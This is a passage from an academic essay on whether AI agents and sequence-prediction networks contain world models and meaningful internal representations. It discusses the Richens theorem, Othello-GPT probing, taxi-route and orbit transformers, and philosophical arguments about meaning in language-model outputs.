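Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the result of their next action, are an exception. Suppose one lever opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3. A short-sighted agent needs to know only that the first lever is better, and would act the same way if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing useful about any single probability if the agent is short-sighted. A frog that only snaps at what is in front of it is arguably similar, so the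 theorem gives no reason to think that the frog contains a predictive model.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions and shows how demanding others are. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of the environment, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that a perfect agent could choose the right button and then move at random, since it would eventually return to the lever. It could then achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying probabilities.

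Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will violate the performance assumption on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test each transition separately. An agent that shops online might predict the result of submitting an order form very accurately but poorly predict the result of opening a page it rarely needs. For transitions that pass the test, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when δ is small, which is faster than 1/√n. However, the test compares the estimate with the true probability, so it can check what an agent has learned about a known environment but cannot show how an unknown one works.

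### A recoverable model and a consulted one

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues use the term in roughly this implicit sense. They note that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) similarly measures how much a policy reveals about the world without considering how the agent works.

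An analyst could recover an accurate model of an environment from an agent that never predicts anything. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If the analyst uses 50 attempts for each, she needs to know which button the agent would press first for 100,000 different goals. An engineer who knew the probabilities could use them to work out all the answers and store them in a table. The analyst could then recover the model from an agent that only looks up its first move in that table.

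A table could not cover all the goals that a general agent can handle, since even a one-step goal can specify any of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of states and actions in this environment. A capable agent of realistic size must therefore use something more compact, and a model that it consults is a plausible candidate. But this argument about efficiency goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

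An agent can also consult a model that an analyst could not recover from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues mention agents that have learned how their environment works but plan badly. Such agents' policies would violate the theorem's assumption, but an analyst might still find the information by probing their activations.

Finding out whether an agent consults a model requires examining how it produces its choices. *Programs as Causal Models* (2013) argues that a program's causal structure determines what it would have done if some part of it had been different, and that such facts can reveal the nature of mental representations. Changing one entry in the table changes the agent's response to one goal, whereas changing what MuZero's dynamics function predicts for one move can affect every line of play that includes that move. If an agent consults a model, a single change to the model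 should have appropriate effects on many different choices.

The interventions on the Sokoban player provide some evidence of this kind, since changing the plan at a few squares altered the whole route. Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model can be circular, because assuming that the agent will respond competently to them is close to assuming that it has a causal model. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem because they observed the agent's responses rather than assuming them. However, they intervened on a plan, which is a product of whatever predicts the consequences of moves. They have not shown that the network contains a separate model that it could use to predict the consequences of any move.

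MuZero is the clearest case of an agent that uses a model to plan, but it does not always need to plan. On Atari games it played well even when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed it only one simulation, so that it chose its moves from the policy alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of earlier searches. MuZero can therefore make a good move with or without looking ahead, and a single move may not show whether it looked ahead.

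### What is the recovered model about?

Neither theorem explains what would give an agent's model its content. The analyst decides in advance what counts as a state and writes the goals in those terms. Suppose a robot has learned to deliver medicines in one hospital, and a hospital in another country has the same floor plan and doors that stick equally often. The robot's policy fits both buildings equally well, so the analyst would recover the same probabilities whichever hospital she had in mind. A function-based account could say that the model is about the hospital where the robot trained, but that answer comes from the robot's history, not from either theorem.

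The theorems also leave little room for misrepresentation, because they show that a successful agent's policy must approximately agree with the facts. If the robot behaves as though a reliable door often sticks, it will perform worse on some goals, and the analyst's estimate may be less accurate. This does not establish that the robot has a false belief about the door.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to doing so. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, which might be wrong about the environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. Egan could accept the mathematics and still treat "the robot thinks the door sticks" as a gloss. A realist would want evidence that some state inside the robot stands for the door and leads it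 to take another corridor.

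## Networks trained to predict moves, routes and orbits

DeepMind trained MuZero to win games, so a model of how a game might develop was useful to it. Other networks are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next move in a game, the next turn in a taxi ride or the next position of a planet. Such a network might predict well by working out what produced the sequence, or by relying on many unrelated regularities, so its training task does not fully describe what it does. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model does nothing except predict because it was trained to predict. Researchers can use games, streets and orbits to test how a network predicts, because they know exactly what produced the sequences.

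### A board decoded from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, some of which may have changed several times.

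Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. The network received no rules, colours or picture of a board, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 is next to C4.

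The network's top-rated move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the seventh layer, but about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network. Their accuracy on the trained network therefore did not come simply from computing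 the board from the list of moves.

To see whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the change in five layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original board from earlier information. If the network used the board, its predictions should have become the moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers counted an error for each of these moves missing from the network's top predictions and for each illegal move that appeared instead. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12 after the intervention, compared with 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially useful because the network could not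 have learned a response to those boards during training.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form, since linear probes could not read it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form that linear probes could read, in which each square is empty, holds one of the current player's discs ("mine") or holds one of the opponent's ("theirs"). At the best layer, linear probes trained on these three categories were right 99.6 per cent of the time, while those for black and white never did better than 75 per cent.

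A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so if we write black as +1 and white as −1, its colour is

c = m × t

If the activations contain m and t separately, a linear probe cannot compute their product, because it only adds up weighted activations. A probe with an extra layer can, which would explain why Li and colleagues needed one.

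The relative labels also suit the task. A move is legal for either player if it traps the other player's discs, so a network that tracks "mine" and "theirs" can apply the same rule on every turn, instead of one rule for black and another for white. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier moves, used only one player's moves.

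The simpler code also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed who owned a disc by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which produced an average of 0.02 errors.

These results matter for the debate about derived content because the first researchers looked for black and white, but the network turned out to be organised differently. An interpreter who was free to assign any content to the activations would not have needed to change her labels. Egan can reply that "mine" and "theirs" is only the gloss that fits best. Nanda and colleagues also warn about projecting preconceptions onto a network. They imagine finding a unit in a physics network whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects.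 The unit encodes distance non-linearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, so which description seems natural depends partly on the interpreter.

### One board or many local rules?

Once memorisation had been ruled out, a better rival explanation was that the network relied on many separate rules, each covering a few situations. If the network always computed the board first and used it to find the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game the moves often appeared first. From that point on, filled squares outnumber empty ones and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But altering the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected,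 with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the alteration. The network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

A 2024 blog post by the pseudonymous writer jylin04 and colleagues claimed that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite this claim and add evidence. They took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. Training a network to predict the next move does little to correct its errors about discs that don't affect that move.

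Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, offer further evidence that language models trained on Othello represent the board. They trained seven models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that an unsupervised method, which does not learn from labelled boards, recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, which makes it less likely that the board representation in Othello-GPT was peculiar to that network.

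These findings conflict less than they seem. "Bag of heuristics" describes how a network computes something, while a probe detects what it has computed. Someone might keep track of a card game using dozens of shortcuts and still know who holds the ace. If local rules reliably produce the right colour for each square, and later layers use the result, the network can represent the board even though no single procedure computes it. The rules may still leave gaps or contradict each other, and probing typical games might not reveal this.

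### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed tests for such gaps that use only a network's predictions. They first explain why checking that each predicted step is legal is not enough. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

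Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. New York's taxi records supplied the start and end points of real rides, and the researchers computed routes between them. They trained separate transformers on three sets of routes:

- 2.9 million shortest routes;
- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they randomly changed the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic;
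- 91 million random walks.

Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and the first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection.

The new tests use the taxi's state, meaning its current intersection and its destination. If two routes lead to the same state, the same continuations are possible after both. To test whether a network's predictions reflect this, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. They then checked whether the network gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. A single turn at or below that threshold counted as a failure.

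A second test used pairs of different states. Suppose that a taxi can go north and then east from one corner, but a park makes this impossible from another. A network with a good map should accept "north, east" at the first corner and reject it at the second. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not the second, and let M be the set of continuations that the network accepts from the first but not the second. The network's recall is the share of real differences that it detects:

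recall = |B ∩ M| / |B|

The network's precision is the share of the distinctions it draws that are real. If a turn were possible from both corners but the network rejected it at the second, its precision would fall.

Finally, the researchers forced detours on the networks. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to continue to the destination. All results in the table are percentages.

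| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection decoded | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Same state treated alike | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Different states: precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Different states: recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour per step | 8 | 3 | 100 |

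The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. If the test routes were similar, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step would have affected about a third of them, and about that many failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

The first test is very strict, so its low scores are harder to interpret. Thirty continuations of 20 turns each involve 600 decisions. A network that was inconsistent at only one decision in 500 would fail about 70 per cent of the time. A network with a good map might therefore score low because of a few errors.

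Vafa and colleagues tried to rule this out by drawing the map that each network's routes implied. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route made no sense otherwise. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips. But the method had to turn each mistake into a street, whether or not anything in the network corresponded to that street.

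The random-walk network also shows that a network can fail the strict test and still navigate. Even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns, 74 per cent of its routes were valid. Its training routes wandered all over the city, whereas the shortest-route network was trained only on the best routes. Millière and Buckner point out that poor performance can have causes other than a lack of the underlying ability, but unfamiliarity with the detours doesn't seem to explain the shortest-route network's failures. A driver with a usable map doesn't need to have practised a particular detour. In this respect the network resembles the maze agent that had only stored values and kept turning left when a barrier blocked the way.

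The two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained got opposite results on the same tests. The version trained on random games treated the same board alike in 98 per cent of cases, and at least 96 per cent of its games remained legal whatever the rate of detours. The version trained on roughly 112,000 championship games scored zero on the first test, and only 5 per cent of its games remained legal when each move had a 10 per cent chance of a random detour. Random play shows a network many situations that experts would avoid, which may explain the difference. But there were also far more random games than championship games, so the difference could be due to the quantity of training games rather than their variety.

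### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the underlying law.

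The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of symbols, much like words in a text. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next symbol. Its predictions for new solar systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

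To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. A few examples never determine a general rule, so every learner tends to favour some rules over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. A network that had already worked out this state should tend to favour rules that depend on it. The test has four steps:

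1. The researchers make up a quantity that depends only on the state.
2. They train the network a little further, on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. They record what the network predicts for other orbits.
4. They repeat this for 100 made-up quantities, and compare the predictions with those of a learner that receives the true state directly.

The overall pattern of predictions matters more than the accuracy of any single one. The network should usually make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, but it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

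The researchers next trained the network to predict force itself. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and divided its new predictions into five samples, which they called galaxies. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different law for each sample:

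- F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of these five formulas don't include distance, and none is close to Newton's law. When a learner received the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law every time. This failure is more informative than the individual formulas, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The formulas therefore shouldn't be read as five theories of gravity inside the network.

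A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so one might object that the training data do not contain the information needed to predict force. Two planets could follow the same orbit, and so produce the same sequence, even if one was a thousand times heavier and felt a thousand times the force. Two results help to answer this objection. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler than the other formulas but still wrong.

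### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the experiment caused the failure. Before training, the symbols for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two symbols, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its symbol had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that cannot place two positions accurately will have trouble calculating the distance between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a non-linear form that they did not test.

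They therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the inputs during training largely solved this problem. They also varied the number of past positions that a network could use. With 100 past positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

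The mathematics of motion suggests why. For a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

Here rₜ is its current position, rₜ₋₁ is its previous position and aₜ is its acceleration. The term 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ is where the planet would be if it continued in a straight line at the same speed. To correct this estimate, the network needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

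Liu and colleagues show that a general-purpose network can develop a quantity that matches Newtonian force, but their study is not a direct replication. Every planet in their data orbited the same sun, and they used linear probes without any interventions. They did not repeat the inductive-bias test, so their networks might have failed it too. They also gave the networks two past positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Networks given a longer record tended to use ellipses and made more accurate long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone did not favour the deeper theory.

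### Four separate tests

The experiments on games, routes and orbits ask different things of a network:

- **Decoding:** can researchers read the state of the world from its activations?
- **Causal use:** if they alter that information, do its outputs change accordingly?
- **Coherence:** does it treat different histories alike when they lead to the same state, and distinguish those that lead to different states?
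- **Transfer:** does what it has learned help with a new task or in unfamiliar conditions?

Success on one test does not guarantee success on another, as a comparison of the main networks shows.

| Network | Decoding | Causal use | Coherence | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good with detours |
| Othello, championship games | Mostly | Some evidence | No | Poor with detours |
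| Taxi, shortest routes | Mostly | Not tested | No | Poor with detours |
| Taxi, random walks | Yes | Not tested | In part | Good with detours |
| Orbits | In part | Not tested | Not tested separately | Poor on new tasks |

The championship version of Othello-GPT is the clearest example of a network that does reasonably well on the first two tests and badly on the others. The stronger probes recovered its board with an error rate of 9.4 per cent at the best layer. When Li and colleagues altered individual squares, changing those that made a predicted move legal usually had a large effect on the prediction. Yet the network treated different sequences of moves leading to the same board as though they led to different boards.

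The version trained on random games passed three tests, and detours did not trouble it, but a detour is only a small change to a familiar task. The inductive-bias test is more demanding. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues used a simpler form of it on networks trained to predict Othello moves. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and measured

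R = P(same answer | same board)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

R and D are both scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained to predict moves from 20 million games scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network's new judgements depend any more on the board. The trained network was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This network was larger than the original Othello-GPT, so the result does not show directly how the original would have done.

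A low score for R may have another explanation, because the test measures what a learner treats as relevant, which is related to what it represents but isn't the same thing. Suppose someone who understands Othello sees a hundred games with unexplained labels. She might guess that the labels depend on who opened more aggressively or on the order of the moves. She would then give different answers for games that reached the same board, even though she could describe that board perfectly. The evidence is more convincing when the new task obviously depends on the state. Vafa and colleagues also trained their networks to judge, for example, whether there were more black or white discs on the board, and the networks with higher scores on the first test tended to do better.

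### Is a patchy map a mistaken map?

A network that fails the coherence test might have an inaccurate map of Manhattan, or it might have no map. Inaccuracy alone is not enough to tell which, because a map can misrepresent a city and still be a map.

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, suggests checking tests of machine intelligence by asking whether we would apply the same standard to humans. Someone might know the way home from the station and from the market without ever having noticed that the two routes cross. At the crossing, the turns she would consider depend on where she came from. She would fail the test that two histories leading to the same place should allow the same continuations, but we would not conclude that she does not mentally represent her neighbourhood. It is more natural to conclude that she represents two routes and has not yet combined them into one map. The taxi networks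 may similarly represent many stretches of road without representing Manhattan as a whole.

Her neighbour, by contrast, believes that a dead-end alley behind the church leads to the river. He believes this whichever way he approaches the church, and he would plan a walk to the river through the alley. This is a clear case of misrepresentation, because one stable state guides his choices and is wrong about a particular alley. A network with one such imaginary street could pass the first coherence test, since it would treat that street as a possible move whatever route it had taken to get there. Consistent errors are therefore better evidence of a mistaken map than inconsistent ones.

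By this standard, the imaginary streets that Vafa and colleagues drew do not yet count as misrepresentations. To show that they do, researchers would have to find a state in the network that corresponds to one of these streets, occurs whenever a route approaches it and leads the network to choose it. They would also have to show that removing the state makes the error disappear. The taxi study did not include interventions, so the streets could still turn out to be misrepresentations.

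Othello-GPT is a better candidate for misrepresentation. When researchers change its internal state for a disc from "theirs" to "mine", the network predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board but may be illegal in the actual game. On a function-based account, training favoured this state because it normally tracks who owns the square, so its content is now false. This still counts as an error even though researchers caused it, just as stimulating a frog's optic nerve with an electrode could produce a false signal. A defender of the deflationary view would say that the state is wrong only relative to the task of predicting legal moves, which people chose.

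The orbit network probably does not misrepresent force. An astronomer who predicts positions from ellipses without a theory of gravity does not have a false theory of gravity. If the network does something similar, its model of orbits could be accurate without representing force. The strange formulas appeared only after further training on forces, which its original task did not require it to track.

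## Large language models

When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, it may answer that bats can. The sentence on the screen might have content, and so might the activity inside the network that produced it. People who ask whether language models "mean anything" often have both in mind, but the answer may not be the same for each.

A language model could have meaningful output, internal content, both, or neither. A photocopier can produce a meaningful copy of a novel even though nothing inside it represents the plot. If a rat's footprints in wet sand happen to form the letters "HI", they are not a greeting, but the rat's place cells may still represent where it is.

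A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the network then adjusts these vectors to account for earlier tokens. The network uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers pretrain the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then fine-tune it to hold useful conversations.

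### The argument that the text is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore what language models write has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

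They extend this point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The word "boot" means something to wear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean part of a car. Something has to determine which convention a speaker is following, though the speaker need not think about it. On their account, Sita's intention can consist simply in her concept of the animal leading her to say "bat".

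They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens often do not correspond to units of meaning. A model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. Transformers can process proteins or brain scans as well as sentences, so nothing marks a model's vectors as language. Finally, randomness in the choice of tokens can make a model answer the same question inconsistently.

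Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that the network starts with. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer updates the vector using the words that came before, so "bat" can have quite different vectors after "the cave" and after "the cricketer". The point about proteins seems to apply to brains too, since nothing in a nerve impulse shows whether it came from the eye or the ear. And developers can remove the random element by always choosing the most probable token, but this would hardly give intentions to a model that had none.

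Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector may change with its context without standing for an animal. That is true, but the second premise then depends on what a model's internal states represent, and how the model splits up text cannot settle that question.

### Words with a history

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, because the proof is Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model could refer to Peano for the same reason.

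Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

Two theories of language suggest how to do without this intention. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. People who knew Aristotle could add to the information associated with his name by dealing with him directly. People today only absorb that information, but they can still talk about him. A language model also absorbs the information, so it might count as a consumer. Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so the comparison works only if one drops that part of his theory.

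On Millikan's theory of language, each use of a word gets its meaning from the word's history, whatever the speaker has in mind. People keep reproducing a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, for example by giving hearers true beliefs. This history helps to explain a language model's output, because the model learned from past uses of the words. It would not explain the trail of an ant that happened to trace an English sentence while crawling across sand.

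Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the model's text has no more meaning of its own than the ant's trail. On their view, readers give both an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote them. This pretence can be useful, because a reader who wants to know whether mammals can fly will learn more by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that a model is sensitive to the statistics of a language and not to its meaning.

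Evans or Millikan could accept that the two models are identical and still say that their words mean different things, because the models learned them from different communities. Physical duplicates can have beliefs about different animals for the same kind of reason. It is also hard to change what words mean without changing the statistics of the text. If "rain" meant traffic, people would use it more often when writing about rush hours and less often when writing about dark clouds, unless their world differed from ours as systematically as their words did.

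Ambiguity is a harder problem for theories that do not appeal to intentions. Suppose a model writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The history of the word "she" does not determine who wore the glasses, though the rest of the conversation may. If it does not, we could say that the text is still meaningful but leaves this open, since it excludes the possibility that neither woman wore glasses.

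On any of these views, the meaning of the text is derived, because it comes from the conventions of English or from a reader's pretence. The text is like the entries in Otto's notebook. Only the model's internal states could satisfy Adams and Aizawa's content condition.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, distinguishes what a text means from what its producer understands, using the example of a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs but cannot read them. The signs mean something to an Egyptologist but nothing to the copier, even though the copier is conscious and draws them on purpose. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might not understand what it writes. This is right, but the analogy is limited because a copier only has to reproduce shapes. A chatbot has to compose new answers to new questions, which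 might require internal states that track more than shapes. In the Chinese room, Searle assumed that rules about shapes would be enough to produce such answers.

### Five conditions on internal states

Goldstein and Levinstein set the text aside and ask whether a model's activations represent anything. They take five conditions from different philosophical theories and argue that language models satisfy them all:

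- The states carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
- They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Relations between the states mirror relations between the things they represent.
- A process of selection gave them their role.

For the first condition, they cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on the Llama-2 models, which learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the location of a place, or the date of an event, from the activations its name produced. For names the probes had not seen, the predictions closely matched the real locations and dates. Some individual units also tracked location or time.

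Some evidence on structure comes from Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's test of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. They showed the model grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples for only some directions, such as north and east, the model could also answer correctly for south and west. This suggests that it had already learned how the directions relate to each other and needed the examples only to connect them to the grid.

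The evidence on reasoning includes a study by Adam Shai and colleagues of how transformers deal with hidden causes. Imagine a machine with two modes. It prints a 1 with probability 0.2 in mode A and with probability 0.8 in mode B. An observer who initially thinks the modes equally likely and then sees a 1 should raise the probability of mode B to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of more complicated machines whose hidden states change over time. The geometry of the activations matched that of the ideal estimates of the hidden states, even when those estimates formed a fractal. The activations also contained information about later symbols that the network did not need for predicting the next one.

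Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the selection condition. Natural selection relies on random mutations and gradient descent does not, but they think this makes no difference, since both processes favour some arrangements over others because of their effects. Critics can reply that pretraining rewards only successful prediction of text. A model could learn to predict an invented language very well even if none of its words referred to anything. If only fine-tuning connects a model's states to the world, then a comparatively small stage of training determines whether those states have content. That would be surprising but not impossible, because a model's fluency does not show that its states have content.

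A more general weakness of the survey is that much of its evidence comes from different models and different states. The probes found locations in Llama-2, for example, while the tests of direction used only GPT-3's answers. A theory of content applies to particular states, so one state has to meet all the conditions that the theory combines.

A better example is grammatical number, which Millière and Buckner discuss. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Researchers can decode number from a model's activations, and erasing that information makes the model worse at choosing the right verb form. In another experiment, models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb could still apply the rule when other words came between them. This is good evidence that language models represent number. But grammatical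 number is a property of words, so the example does not show that the models represent keys or cabinets.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system may satisfy their conditions to different degrees. Even a Roomba robot vacuum may satisfy some of them slightly. They think the case for language models is much stronger, but they also mention failures. For example, a model can learn that A is B and still be unable to say that B is A.

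### Representation or a very large table?

A sceptic might say that a language model only retrieves answers it has memorised. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this possibility seriously and gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent a feature z:

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit this information.
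3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, which means behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures information by how much z reduces the uncertainty about R:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here H(R) is the entropy of R, and H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known. Suppose z is the location of a cat that is equally likely to be indoors or out. R has two values, one for each location, and matches the cat's location 90 per cent of the time wherever the cat is. Then H(R) is 1 bit and H(R | z) is about 0.47 bits, so R carries about 0.53 bits of information about the cat's location. The first condition requires only that this number be above zero, which is easy to achieve. The other three conditions rule out more cases. For example, someone who uses a map of Toronto to soak up spilled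 milk has information about the city but does not exploit it.

A look-up table would not need such states, but it would fail on new inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for tests that a model could not pass from memory. In one, Othello-GPT did well on games with openings that the researchers had removed from its training data. Another is Patel and Pavlick's experiment on colour.

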